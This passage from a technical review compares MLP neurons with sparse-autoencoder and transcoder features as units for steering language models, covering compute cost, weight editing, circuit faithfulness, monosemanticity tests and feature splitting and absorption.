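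The shortcut doesn't always work. Gao and colleagues' SAEs keep only the k largest feature values at each token, so the code has to compute every feature's value to determine whether a particular feature is on. Arad and colleagues' steering formula also needs the full encoder, because it scales the edit by the largest activation of any feature.

Scaling a neuron takes no more computation than clamping a feature, since the model has already computed the neuron's activation. In well-written code, the difference in run time between the two kinds of method is therefore negligible.

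Software may be a bigger obstacle to steering than the added computation. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that fast inference systems expect a fixed sequence of computations, and intervening in the middle of a run interrupts it. The paper accepts that more engineering could solve the problem, but proposes changing the model's weights instead.

### Writing the change into the weights

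Some interventions need no extra code at run time because changing the weights has exactly the same effect. To multiply a neuron's activation by 3 at every token, an engineer can multiply its output-weight vector by 3. To fix the activation at 5, the engineer can set that vector to zero and add five times the original vector to the block's output as a bias, a constant added at every token. A feature direction added at constant strength can also become a bias. In Gemma 2, that bias has to go after the normalisation that follows the MLP, so the model's code must allow a bias there.

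Clamping a feature isn't equivalent to adding a fixed bias, because the amount added depends on how active the feature already is, though at high steering strengths a constant would be a close approximation. A bias also wouldn't match the intervention in DSI's one-word tasks, which applies only at the last token of the prompt, because a bias would apply at every token.

Steer2Edit makes a less direct change. Sun and colleagues start with a steering vector. They have the model answer a set of prompts, sort the answers by whether they show the desired behaviour, and subtract the average block output for one group from that for the other. This gives a direction v for each attention block and each MLP. For every attention head and MLP neuron, they then compute g, the cosine between v and the component's average output. In simplified notation, the size of the edit is

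(|g| − t) / c if |g| is greater than t, and 0 otherwise

where t and c are constants. Components that have little to do with the behaviour therefore stay unchanged. With t at 0.2 and c at 0.2, a neuron with a g of 0.15 gets no edit, while one with a g of 0.3 gets an edit of size 0.5.

For an MLP neuron, the edit adds a multiple of v to its output-weight vector, with the sign chosen so that the neuron's average output moves towards the behaviour. Unlike scaling the neuron, this changes what it writes rather than how much. The effect also grows and shrinks with the neuron's activation, whereas a bias has a constant effect.

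Steer2Edit's formula needs no gradients or training, but someone has to generate and sort the answers it uses. Sun and colleagues also chose three settings for each behaviour by testing combinations on separate validation data. They report that, at equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest of three steering methods by 17.2% on resisting jailbreaks, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. None of the three used SAE features, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether neurons or features work better.

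The reasoning result also matters for how much compute steering uses. Running the whole SAE at every token adds about 10% to the compute, so the model would have to write about 9% fewer tokens to offset it. With the single dot product, almost any change in answer length affects total compute more than the intervention does.

Changing the weights also applies the same intervention to everyone who uses that copy of the model. A service that steers each request towards a different concept would need a separate copy for each concept, or a way to switch between sets of edits. A steering vector for Gemma 2 9B takes about 7 kilobytes, and the service can use a different one for each request.

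## Which units match the model's own computation

Neurons take little work to prepare, but this advantage would matter little if learned features matched the model's computation much better. Researchers have tested how well each kind of unit matches that computation by building circuits from the units, replacing parts of the model with sparse substitutes, and transferring single variables from one prompt to another. Neurons do better in these tests than their reputation suggests, but some of the tests provide little evidence about steering.

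### Faithfulness and completeness

Circuit faithfulness is the share of a behaviour that survives when the experimenter averages every unit outside the circuit. Arora and colleagues pair it with a second measure, completeness, for which they average the circuit's own units instead:

completeness = (rest − all averaged) / (intact model − all averaged)

Here "rest" is the score with the circuit disabled and everything else working normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain without the circuit.

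Suppose the logit gap between the right and wrong verbs is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything averaged. If a circuit produces a gap of 3.6 alone and the rest of the model produces 0.4 without it, its faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1. Suppose instead that the model has two mechanisms, either of which can produce the full gap of 4. A circuit containing only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value. Switching off its units would not suppress the behaviour, because the other mechanism would still produce the full gap.

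Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some components work against the right answer. Leaving them out might raise the gap from 4 to 6, a faithfulness of 1.5. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore uses two measures. One is the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, so a 1.5 raises the score. The other is the average distance from 1, so a 1.5 counts as an error of 0.5. The first is useful for finding components that strengthen a behaviour, and the second for explaining everything the model does.

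A circuit can behave very differently from the whole model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a task in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. One attribution method's circuits in Gemma 2 2B had an average faithfulness of 3.2, which means they favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the whole model did. Most circuits in this part of the benchmark consist of attention heads and entire MLPs, so they don't show whether neurons or features are better units.

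### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues made that comparison on subject–verb agreement, using the Llama 3.1 8B base model and four sentence templates.

| Template | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
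| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each template, attribution scores were computed on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. The k highest-scoring units formed a circuit, which was tested on 40 other pairs, for many values of k. The candidate units were MLP hidden activations, the coordinates of three vectors (MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream), and Llama Scope SAE features for the same three vectors. Each SAE had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

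The output projection explains why circuits of hidden activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. It spreads each neuron's contribution over all 4,096 output coordinates, and each coordinate sums contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. If five neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural, a circuit of hidden activations needs only those five units. A circuit of output coordinates might need thousands of units to pass on the same five contributions, and those units would also include every other neuron's contribution.

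The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for hidden activations varied more than those for output coordinates and had more extreme values, so a few units accounted for a larger share of the total. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden activations were spread more evenly through the model.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits to perform equally well. Switching to RelP closed this gap by improving neuron circuits considerably and circuits of MLP-output SAE features slightly. It did not improve circuits of residual-stream SAE features. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete.

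Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, and 200 is fewer than one in 10,000. The task also depends on the attention blocks, which keep running and carry the grammatical number of "secretaries" over to "cars", where the model predicts the verb. In a larger circuit for this template, the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural, while those at "cars" are mostly in the last layers and track the form of the upcoming verb.

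The comparison favored SAEs in one respect. An SAE circuit could include the reconstruction error, a whole vector that no feature describes, as a single unit if its attribution score was high enough. Neurons also did well when the attribution step used only the original sentences, without their counterparts, requiring considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, including SAE features.

The results for Gemma are similar but slightly less favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B with SAE dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and Gemma 2 9B with the smaller size. Hidden activations again gave far smaller circuits than output coordinates, and came close to SAE features but did not clearly beat them. The larger dictionary made little difference.

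Neurons and SAE features are roughly equal on grammatical agreement in three models. That may not hold for less common behaviours. Almost every sentence requires agreement, so a model is probably more likely to have neurons dedicated to it than to a concept that comes up once in a million words.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A dictionary can also contain the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared every feature in 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. They call a feature a neuron feature if both of these cosines exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, for the same neuron:

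- the cosine between the feature's encoder vector and the sum, or the difference, of the neuron's up and gate weights;
- the cosine between the feature's decoder vector and the neuron's output vector.

Matches this close are practically impossible by chance. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so the best match for a random direction among a layer's 20,480 neuron directions would have a cosine of about 0.1. In most of the transcoders, the features also fall into two visible groups, those that are close to a neuron on both measures and those that are not.

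The table shows neuron features as a percentage of the dictionary and of all feature activations, for Gemma Scope transcoders with 262,000 features per layer. The figures for two thirds of the way up the model come from a single layer and use a threshold of 0.6. The last two columns are averages over half the model and use a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Dictionary, two thirds up | Activations, two thirds up | Activations, first half | Activations, second half |
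|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 22 | 55 |

Neuron features account for a much larger share of activations than of dictionary entries because, on average, they fire over ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size because larger models have more neurons per layer, while the dictionary stays the same size.

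Other model families vary more. Averaged over the second half of the model, neuron features account for more than half of activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the transcoder for Qwen 3 1.7B, they account for only 14%, a smaller share than in the first half. In the last third of the layers, neuron features also make up at least 40% of the feature nodes in attribution graphs (diagrams of which units influenced an output) for all but one of the transcoders tested.

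These results apply only partly to SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained SAEs on one layer's MLP output and found that, at a looser threshold of 0.5, neuron features made up 4% of the dictionary and 19% of activations. They didn't examine residual-stream SAEs, which most feature-steering work uses.

### Retraining with a different random seed

If a feature reflects something in the model, a transcoder trained from a different random initialization should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their initialization. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

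In a dictionary of 262,000 features, about 20,400 recurred, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Almost 90% of the neuron features recurred, compared with about 3% of the rest. In a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 recurred, which is close to the number of neurons if each is counted twice, once for each sign.

However, these were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features at each token. With JumpReLU, the design that Gemma Scope uses, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recurred without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this exception without explaining it, and it is hard to reconcile with their summary that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

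Short training may also explain some of the instability. Each TopK run used about 490 million tokens, while the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder vectors of features that weren't neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 after training with their own random starting values. That alone would make two runs differ, even if longer training would have made them agree.

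The training objective does little to determine which dictionary a transcoder learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoder vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Since very different dictionaries can reach the same loss, a good loss doesn't show that a dictionary's features are the model's own units.

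An earlier study, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), found a related problem in SAEs for models of artificial languages. Some features had a clear meaning, but changing them didn't have the intended effect. When the training objective included a term that used the data's structure, the resulting features had predictable effects.

### How an MLP responds to small changes

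A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output on ordinary text and still be wrong about how that output would change if the input changed. The Jacobian describes these responses. It is a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features:

J = d₁e₁ᵀ + d₂e₂ᵀ + …

Each feature j has an encoder vector eⱼ and a decoder vector dⱼ. A small change v in the input changes the feature's activation by eⱼ·v, which adds (eⱼ·v)dⱼ to the output.

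Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, each flattened into a vector. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all its other features together scored only 0.05. In the later layers of six Gemma Scope transcoders, the same number of the MLP's most active neurons, which require no training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder.

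Neurons have an advantage in this test because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. This advantage doesn't explain the whole transcoder's low score, because an accurate substitute for the MLP would respond to changes in its input as the MLP does, whatever units it used.

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream changes the input of every later MLP, so a researcher who used transcoders to predict how those MLPs would respond could be badly misled. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only very small changes, and steering often uses large ones. Their results don't show whether either kind of unit predicts the response to large changes.

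### Replacement models and reconstruction error

A replacement model uses sparse substitutes for the original MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the most active neurons as substitutes, using KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities move from the original ones. Neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in all the models compared, but only with a trained linear map in each layer. Without the maps, neurons did badly on both KL divergence and reconstruction. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction was worse than if each MLP had always given its average output. Each map in that model has 2,560 × 2,560 weights, or about 6.6 million.

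The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer retain most of the information needed for later computation, because a linear map can recover it. But the training objective included the KL divergence, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report giving the transcoders similar fine-tuning, so neurons might not outperform the transcoders if both methods had the same extra training.

Adding a learned connection directly from the MLP's input removed much or all of the transcoders' advantage in reconstruction, depending on the model, but didn't bring the predictions closer to the original model's.

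Arora and colleagues cite two studies of reconstruction error in SAEs. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random error of the same size did. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map could predict much of the error from the original activation. An SAE may therefore consistently miss some of what the model uses.

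The replacement score estimates how much of the influence on an output passes through identified units rather than through error terms, which have no description. Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, the range researchers usually work in, but TopK transcoders didn't. However, the median score fell from 0.62 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.49 for Gemma 3 27B, and it was 0.40 for Qwen 3 14B. In the larger models, half or more of the influence therefore passed through error terms.

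For someone explaining an output, that is a serious gap. It usually matters less for steering, where the standard method adds the error back.

### Transferring a variable between prompts

MIB also tests whether a set of units holds a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For example, the experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and on 30 + 47, which doesn't, then repeats the first run with the chosen units set to their values from the second. If those units hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

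Mueller and colleagues did this at many layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared plain coordinates of the residual stream, features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and directions trained for each variable. They trained a mask to choose which coordinates or features to transfer. The table shows the percentage of transfers that produced the predicted result, averaged over layers. The first two variables come from multiple-choice science questions.

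| Variable and model | Trained directions | Plain coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Answer letter, Llama | 88 | 85 | 74 |
| Position of the answer, Gemma | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the answer, Llama | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Carry, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carry, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 |

SAE features scored 9 to 14 percentage points below plain residual-stream coordinates in five of the six rows and about the same in the other. Using only the best layer gave a similar pattern. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they aren't MLP neurons, and the residual stream has no privileged basis. The result counts against SAEs but isn't direct evidence for MLP neurons.

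This also doesn't mean that individual coordinates are meaningful, because a mask can choose many coordinates at once, and transferring the entire vector was enough to locate a variable in some layers. The method that did best on most variables learned its own directions from examples. In the later shared task described by Arad and colleagues, one team improved on the benchmark's results with low-dimensional and nonlinear transformations, which suggests that some variables don't correspond to a fixed direction.

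### What removing units shows about steering

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the effects of removing neurons with those of removing features. Earlier work by Feucht and colleagues had traced much of this ability to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. A Llama Scope transcoder for that layer had 87 features that wrote to the same part of the MLP's output, and 63 of them closely resembled neurons in what they wrote.

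Subtracting the contributions of all 87 features lowered accuracy to 30.6%, almost as far as removing the neurons did. Subtracting just the contributions of the 63 neuron-like features lowered accuracy only to 75.2%. The other 24 features had no noticeable effect by themselves, even at four times their normal contribution. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard these 24 as artefacts of incomplete training.

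The numbers don't fit that explanation very well. If the 24 features did nothing, removing them along with the 63 shouldn't have caused a further drop of 45 percentage points. The 24 may carry enough of the signal to keep addition working when the 63 are removed, as in the example of two redundant mechanisms. Testing groups of units one at a time can therefore miss units that matter for suppression.

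Shabalin and Piotrowski used attribution to find 41 neurons linked to expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, and multiplied their output vectors by −4. On a test with impossible puzzles, the share of conversations that another model rated as clearly frustrated fell from 66% to 31%. This shows that neurons found by attribution can change behaviour in open-ended conversation as well as in one-word answers. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no control with randomly chosen neurons, and don't expect the edit to work better than removing a single direction from the model's weights.

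Both experiments are better evidence about steering than reconstruction error or replacement scores, which measure how much of the model a whole set of units can account for. Steering with one feature requires only that its direction have the right effect, even if the other features are wrong. A feature that appears in only one training run may still steer well, so instability across seeds is a reason to doubt an explanation based on that feature, but not necessarily to reject it for steering.

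The agreement circuits are mainly useful for deciding which units to try. They suggest that an experimenter doesn't have to train a dictionary before looking for a small set of influential units, at least for behaviours as common as agreement.

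## Whether one unit stands for one concept

If a unit labeled "baseball" also responds to court cases, raising it to get text about baseball may bring in court cases too, because the unit writes along the same vector whenever it is active. Labels usually come from the small part of a unit's range where it is most active, so a label can be accurate there and still miss most of what the unit responds to.

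*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a reason to expect that even a model's cleanest neurons respond to more than one concept. Detecting Python code is so useful for predicting text that a model may have a neuron dedicated to it. The same neuron could also respond to some rare fact that never comes up near Python code, since the two would hardly ever interfere. Anyone who read the examples that activate the neuron most would see only code. According to the paper, nobody had yet rigorously shown that any neuron in a transformer language model was monosemantic.

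### How well activations separate concepts

The early case for SAE features rested on interpretability ratings. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the MLP of a very small language model. A person rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, and a language model described each unit and tried to predict its activations from that description. Features scored higher than neurons on both tests.

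Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, replaced ratings with a statistic. They took texts that people had already sorted into k concepts, such as four kinds of news story, and recorded how active each unit was on the texts for each concept. The score for a unit is

separability = √((H(pooled) − average H(separate)) / log₂ k)

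where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. "Pooled" mixes the activations for all concepts in equal parts, and "separate" takes one concept at a time. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if its activations for different concepts never overlap.

Suppose a unit is either high or low, and is high on 80% of sports stories and 20% of business stories. The pooled distribution is half high and half low, so its entropy is 1 bit, while the entropy of each separate distribution is 0.72 bits. The score is the square root of the difference, √0.28, or 0.53.

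Gemma 2 2B's units had average scores between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets, and the roughly 65,000 features of an SAE averaged between 0.45 and 0.71. Larger and sparser SAEs scored higher. However, the "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer. The stream has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be monosemantic. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the study as evidence that features are more monosemantic than a model's neurons, but the study didn't test MLP neurons.

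The score also favours units that rarely fire. Fereidouni and colleagues give a 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept, so a feature that fired on a single text would get a 1. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) notes that features for different facts can look separate by chance, because each fact activates only a few features. That paper groups facts by relation to avoid the problem, and still finds features more monosemantic than neurons.

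A unit can score high and still respond to more than one concept. For example, a unit whose activation is always 5 on sports stories and 10 on business stories would score 1. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, but that doesn't help someone steering with it, because its vector is associated with both subjects. One SAE feature they picked out as highly separable had an activation of 62 on a story about a Microsoft contract, 50 on one about Olympic doping and 62 on one about a hurricane.

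### Suppressing one concept and sparing the others

Fereidouni and colleagues then tested whether better separation allows more precise edits. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. For example, if the target is sports and a value of 4 is three times as common on sports stories as on all other topics combined, the probability is 0.75, and APP reduces the activation from 4 to 1. APP does not change values far outside the target's normal range.

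They applied APP after the last layer, only at the token where the model names a text's category, and measured how far accuracy fell for the target category and for the others. The table shows these drops in percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, using the sparser of the two 65,000-feature SAEs.

| Dataset | Coordinates: target | Coordinates: others | SAE: target | SAE: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
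| News topics | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Emotions | 6.6 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| Named entities | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |

Fereidouni and colleagues scored precision as the fall for the target minus the average fall for the others. They repeated the test with four SAEs and also scored the model's confidence in its answers. The SAE edits did better in 38 of 40 comparisons.

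Some of this advantage comes from the SAE edits being stronger. Because the score is a difference, an edit that removes more of the target can score higher even if it also does more damage elsewhere. On parts of speech, the SAE edit took almost half as many points from the other categories as from the target, while the edit to plain coordinates took less than a fifth as many. By this ratio, the SAE edit was more selective on the last three datasets and slightly less selective on news topics. In a second model, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the SAE edits also made predictions of ordinary text much worse, raising perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with at most 0.3 for edits to coordinates.

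The SAE's advantage disappeared when Fereidouni and colleagues set the most relevant units to zero instead of scaling them down selectively. SAE features then did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. On parts of speech, zeroing features lowered accuracy by 68 points for both the target and everything else. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) likewise found that masking only part of a feature's activation range removed about as much of the target concept as masking the whole feature, and did less harm to related concepts.

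The usual way to suppress a feature is to clamp it to zero, which removes its activation at every level. Clamping therefore gains little from the feature being active at different levels for different concepts.

### The top of the range

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared MLP neurons with transcoder features using sort evaluations. A language model is given ten excerpts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B and one new excerpt, and has to identify which unit the new one activates. If a unit responds to unrelated things, its excerpts are harder to tell apart from another unit's.

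When the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as Gemma Scope features. When the excerpts came from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse. The test is fairly lenient on both, because the judge only has to distinguish two units. A unit that responds to two unrelated concepts, such as apologies and dates, would still pass easily against one that responds to chemistry.

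This result suggests that a label drawn from top examples is a better guide to raising a neuron than to suppressing it. Raising a neuron pushes its activation to the top of its range or beyond, where it normally responds to the concept in the label. Suppressing it also removes its weaker activations, which occur with many other subjects. But sort evaluations only test what activates a unit, so checking this would require steering.

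Transcoder features can have cleaner labels than neurons without having cleaner effects. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a feature that copies a neuron typically fires about a third as often. It leaves out many of the neuron's weaker activations, so its label fits more of its activation range. But raising the feature has nearly the same effect as raising the neuron.

Other features combine neurons in a useful way. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" and found three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, but none dedicated to the colour. The transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. Without a feature dictionary, someone steering towards red would have to find such a mixture another way. The example is a single prompt, and they treat it as preliminary.

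### Neurons scored as if they were SAE features

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested MLP neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs, once with every neuron and once with only the ten most active neurons at each token. The SAEs in the comparison were trained on MLP outputs. GPT-4o described each unit, and each description was scored by how well GPT-4o could use it to predict which of 14 new texts would activate the unit. For 50 units of each kind in Gemma, one of the researchers also read the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing where the units came from.

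| Units | Description score, Gemma 2 2B | Description score, Llama 3.1 8B | No clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.82 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | – | 23 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.81 | 32 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.66 | – |

Keeping only the strongest activations almost eliminated the gap between neurons and SAE features, which is consistent with the sort evaluations. But the scores aren't very informative. By Ye and colleagues' description of the test, only two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so answering "no" every time would score 0.86, which is higher than any score in the table.

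The manual check is small, but it is more informative about steering. The annotator found no pattern in most of the neurons or SAE features, whereas an automatic labelling system may still give each one a plausible label. Transcoders did better mainly because more of their features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. For each of the four kinds of unit, between 8 and 11 out of 50 responded to broader concepts.

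SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about something, such as Japan's continent, without changing others, such as its capital. Edits changed the intended fact in at most 1.2% of cases, whether they used SAE features, transcoder features or neurons. The other facts stayed the same at least 94% of the time, but an edit that does almost nothing can easily achieve that.

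### Detecting a concept with one unit

Sparse probing means choosing a concept and looking for a unit that detects it. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects including sentiment, computer code and toxicity. For each task, they picked the unit whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a simple classifier on that unit alone. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random "yes" text a higher value than a random "no" text, so guessing gives 0.5.

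Neurons scored higher on average in all nine pairings of a model with a transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, they averaged 0.877 and the transcoder 0.849. Neurons were better on 70 tasks and the transcoder on 18, with little difference on the other 25.

A high probing score doesn't show that a neuron or feature is labeled correctly. Ye and colleagues probed Gemma 2 2B and got an accuracy of 0.85 from SAE features and 0.83 from neurons, but they also got 0.80 from a model with random weights. Much of the score must therefore come from differences in wording that any network preserves. A neuron chosen by probing may only be correlated with the concept and respond most strongly to something else.

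The tasks on which transcoders consistently did better involved detecting two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Half the texts for each phrase contained it, and the others contained only one of its words in the relevant position, so a unit that detected just one word would do badly. They looked for the best unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B.

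A single transcoder feature had an average AUC of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the layer, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for a single neuron. Eight neurons together reached 0.98 to 0.99, so the information was spread over several neurons. The text on which each chosen unit was most active contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons, which is the clearest advantage for dictionaries in any of these tests.

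The size of the advantage depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary also work alone, 2.6% for an ordinary transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. The two transcoders had similar AUCs, so you couldn't tell from the AUC alone which one had features for the phrases.

Neurons did much better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. For 20.1% of the phrases, the top text for the best expert neuron contained the phrase. Each layer has about 90,000 expert neurons, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B, which may allow more of them to be specific. Other differences between the models may also contribute. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most of the leading open models now use this design, which makes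 the poor results from ordinary models less representative.

A good dictionary is likely to have a feature that detects a specific phrase, such as "social security", but that feature may not make the model write about it. These features are in early layers, where Arad and colleagues found that features rarely have high output scores.

A feature can also detect a word without distinguishing its meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18–36% of the SAE features active on ambiguous words respond to the word's form regardless of its sense. Neuronpedia labels one of them "intensifying adjectives", although it fires on 232 unrelated words. Raising such a feature to get one sense of a word will also affect its other senses. The paper recommends checking whether a feature's top examples all share a word and, if they do, testing whether the feature distinguishes that word's senses.

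### Splitting and absorption

A concept could be spread over many features even if every feature had one clear meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the requirement that each feature represent one concept from the requirement that each concept have one feature. Feature splitting and absorption violate the second requirement.

Suppose a small SAE has one feature for baseball, which a larger SAE splits into three, for match reports, player trades and stadiums. Suppose each of the three decoder directions is 0.8 times a shared baseball direction plus 0.6 times its own topic direction, where the baseball direction and the three topic directions are all at right angles to each other. Raising the trades feature by 300 moves the residual stream 240 along the baseball direction and 180 along the trades direction, so the model may write about contracts when the experimenter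 wanted baseball in general. Raising all three features by 100 also moves it 240 along the baseball direction, but only 60 along each topic direction.

Suppression is harder, because clamping one of the three features to zero leaves the other two active. Someone who searches the labels should therefore look for related features before choosing one. Tagged texts can also help reveal this problem. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that if a feature fires almost only on texts with a certain tag but misses many of them, it probably stands for a narrower category than the tag. If it fires on most of them but also on many other texts, its category is probably broader.

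Absorption makes a feature that looks general fail to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for "snake", and the training loss adds a penalty λ for each active feature. Representing the token "snake" with both features adds 2λ. If the snake feature's decoder direction also includes the direction for starting with S, that feature can represent the token alone, which adds only λ. The reconstruction is just as good, so training favours this arrangement. The S feature then fires on "sun" and "salt" but not on "snake".

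Ye and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Its top examples would all be US cities, so the label "US cities" would look right. But someone who clamped it to zero to stop a model mentioning US cities would miss two of the most likely ones. Conversely, raising a feature that has absorbed a broader concept also brings in that concept.

SAEBench measures absorption using the first letters of words, as the share of the signal for a letter that comes from features other than the main ones for that letter. Ye and colleagues found averages of 0.09 for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B, and practically zero for neurons. The model's training doesn't penalize each active neuron, so there is no benefit in merging concepts to keep fewer neurons active. But the low score is weak evidence that neurons are better units, since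 the neurons of an untrained model also scored below 0.01. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't see splitting or absorption in their transcoders under ordinary training, so the problem may depend on the kind of dictionary.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Training runs also differ in the features that someone is likely to see firing. In the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, features that recurred in a second run accounted for 30% of all feature activations in a dictionary of 32,000 features, and 14% in a dictionary of a million.

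A label applies to a feature in one particular dictionary. Two dictionaries may both have a feature labelled "baseball" but with different decoder directions, and a steering strength that works for one may be wrong for the other. Repeating a result from steering with an SAE feature therefore requires the same SAE as well as the same model. For a neuron, the same model, the layer, the neuron's number and the change in its activation are enough.

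A concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another, so someone with several dictionaries for the same layer can search them all and test each candidate feature by steering.

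## Loss of coherence and unintended changes in behaviour

A neuron or feature is unlikely to match a concept perfectly. Suppose the residual stream represents baseball along one direction, and an experimenter steers with a unit vector whose cosine with that direction is 0.7. Each unit added moves the stream 0.7 units along the baseball direction and √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71 units at right angles to it. To move the stream 10 units along the baseball direction, the experimenter has to add 14.3 units, which also moves the stream 10.2 units at right angles.

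The sideways movement does no harm unless it affects later layers. A later neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input weights, so movement at right angles to those weights has no effect on it. Suppose a neuron for gambling has input weights at right angles to the baseball direction and at a cosine of 0.5 to the sideways part, and fires only once the stream has moved 5 units along those weights. Adding 10 units of the steering vector moves the stream 3.6 units along them, so the neuron doesn't fire. Adding 20 units moves it 7.1 units, so the neuron fires and the model may start writing about bets. The ratio of sideways to intended movement is the same in both cases, but the unintended change appears only at the higher strength.

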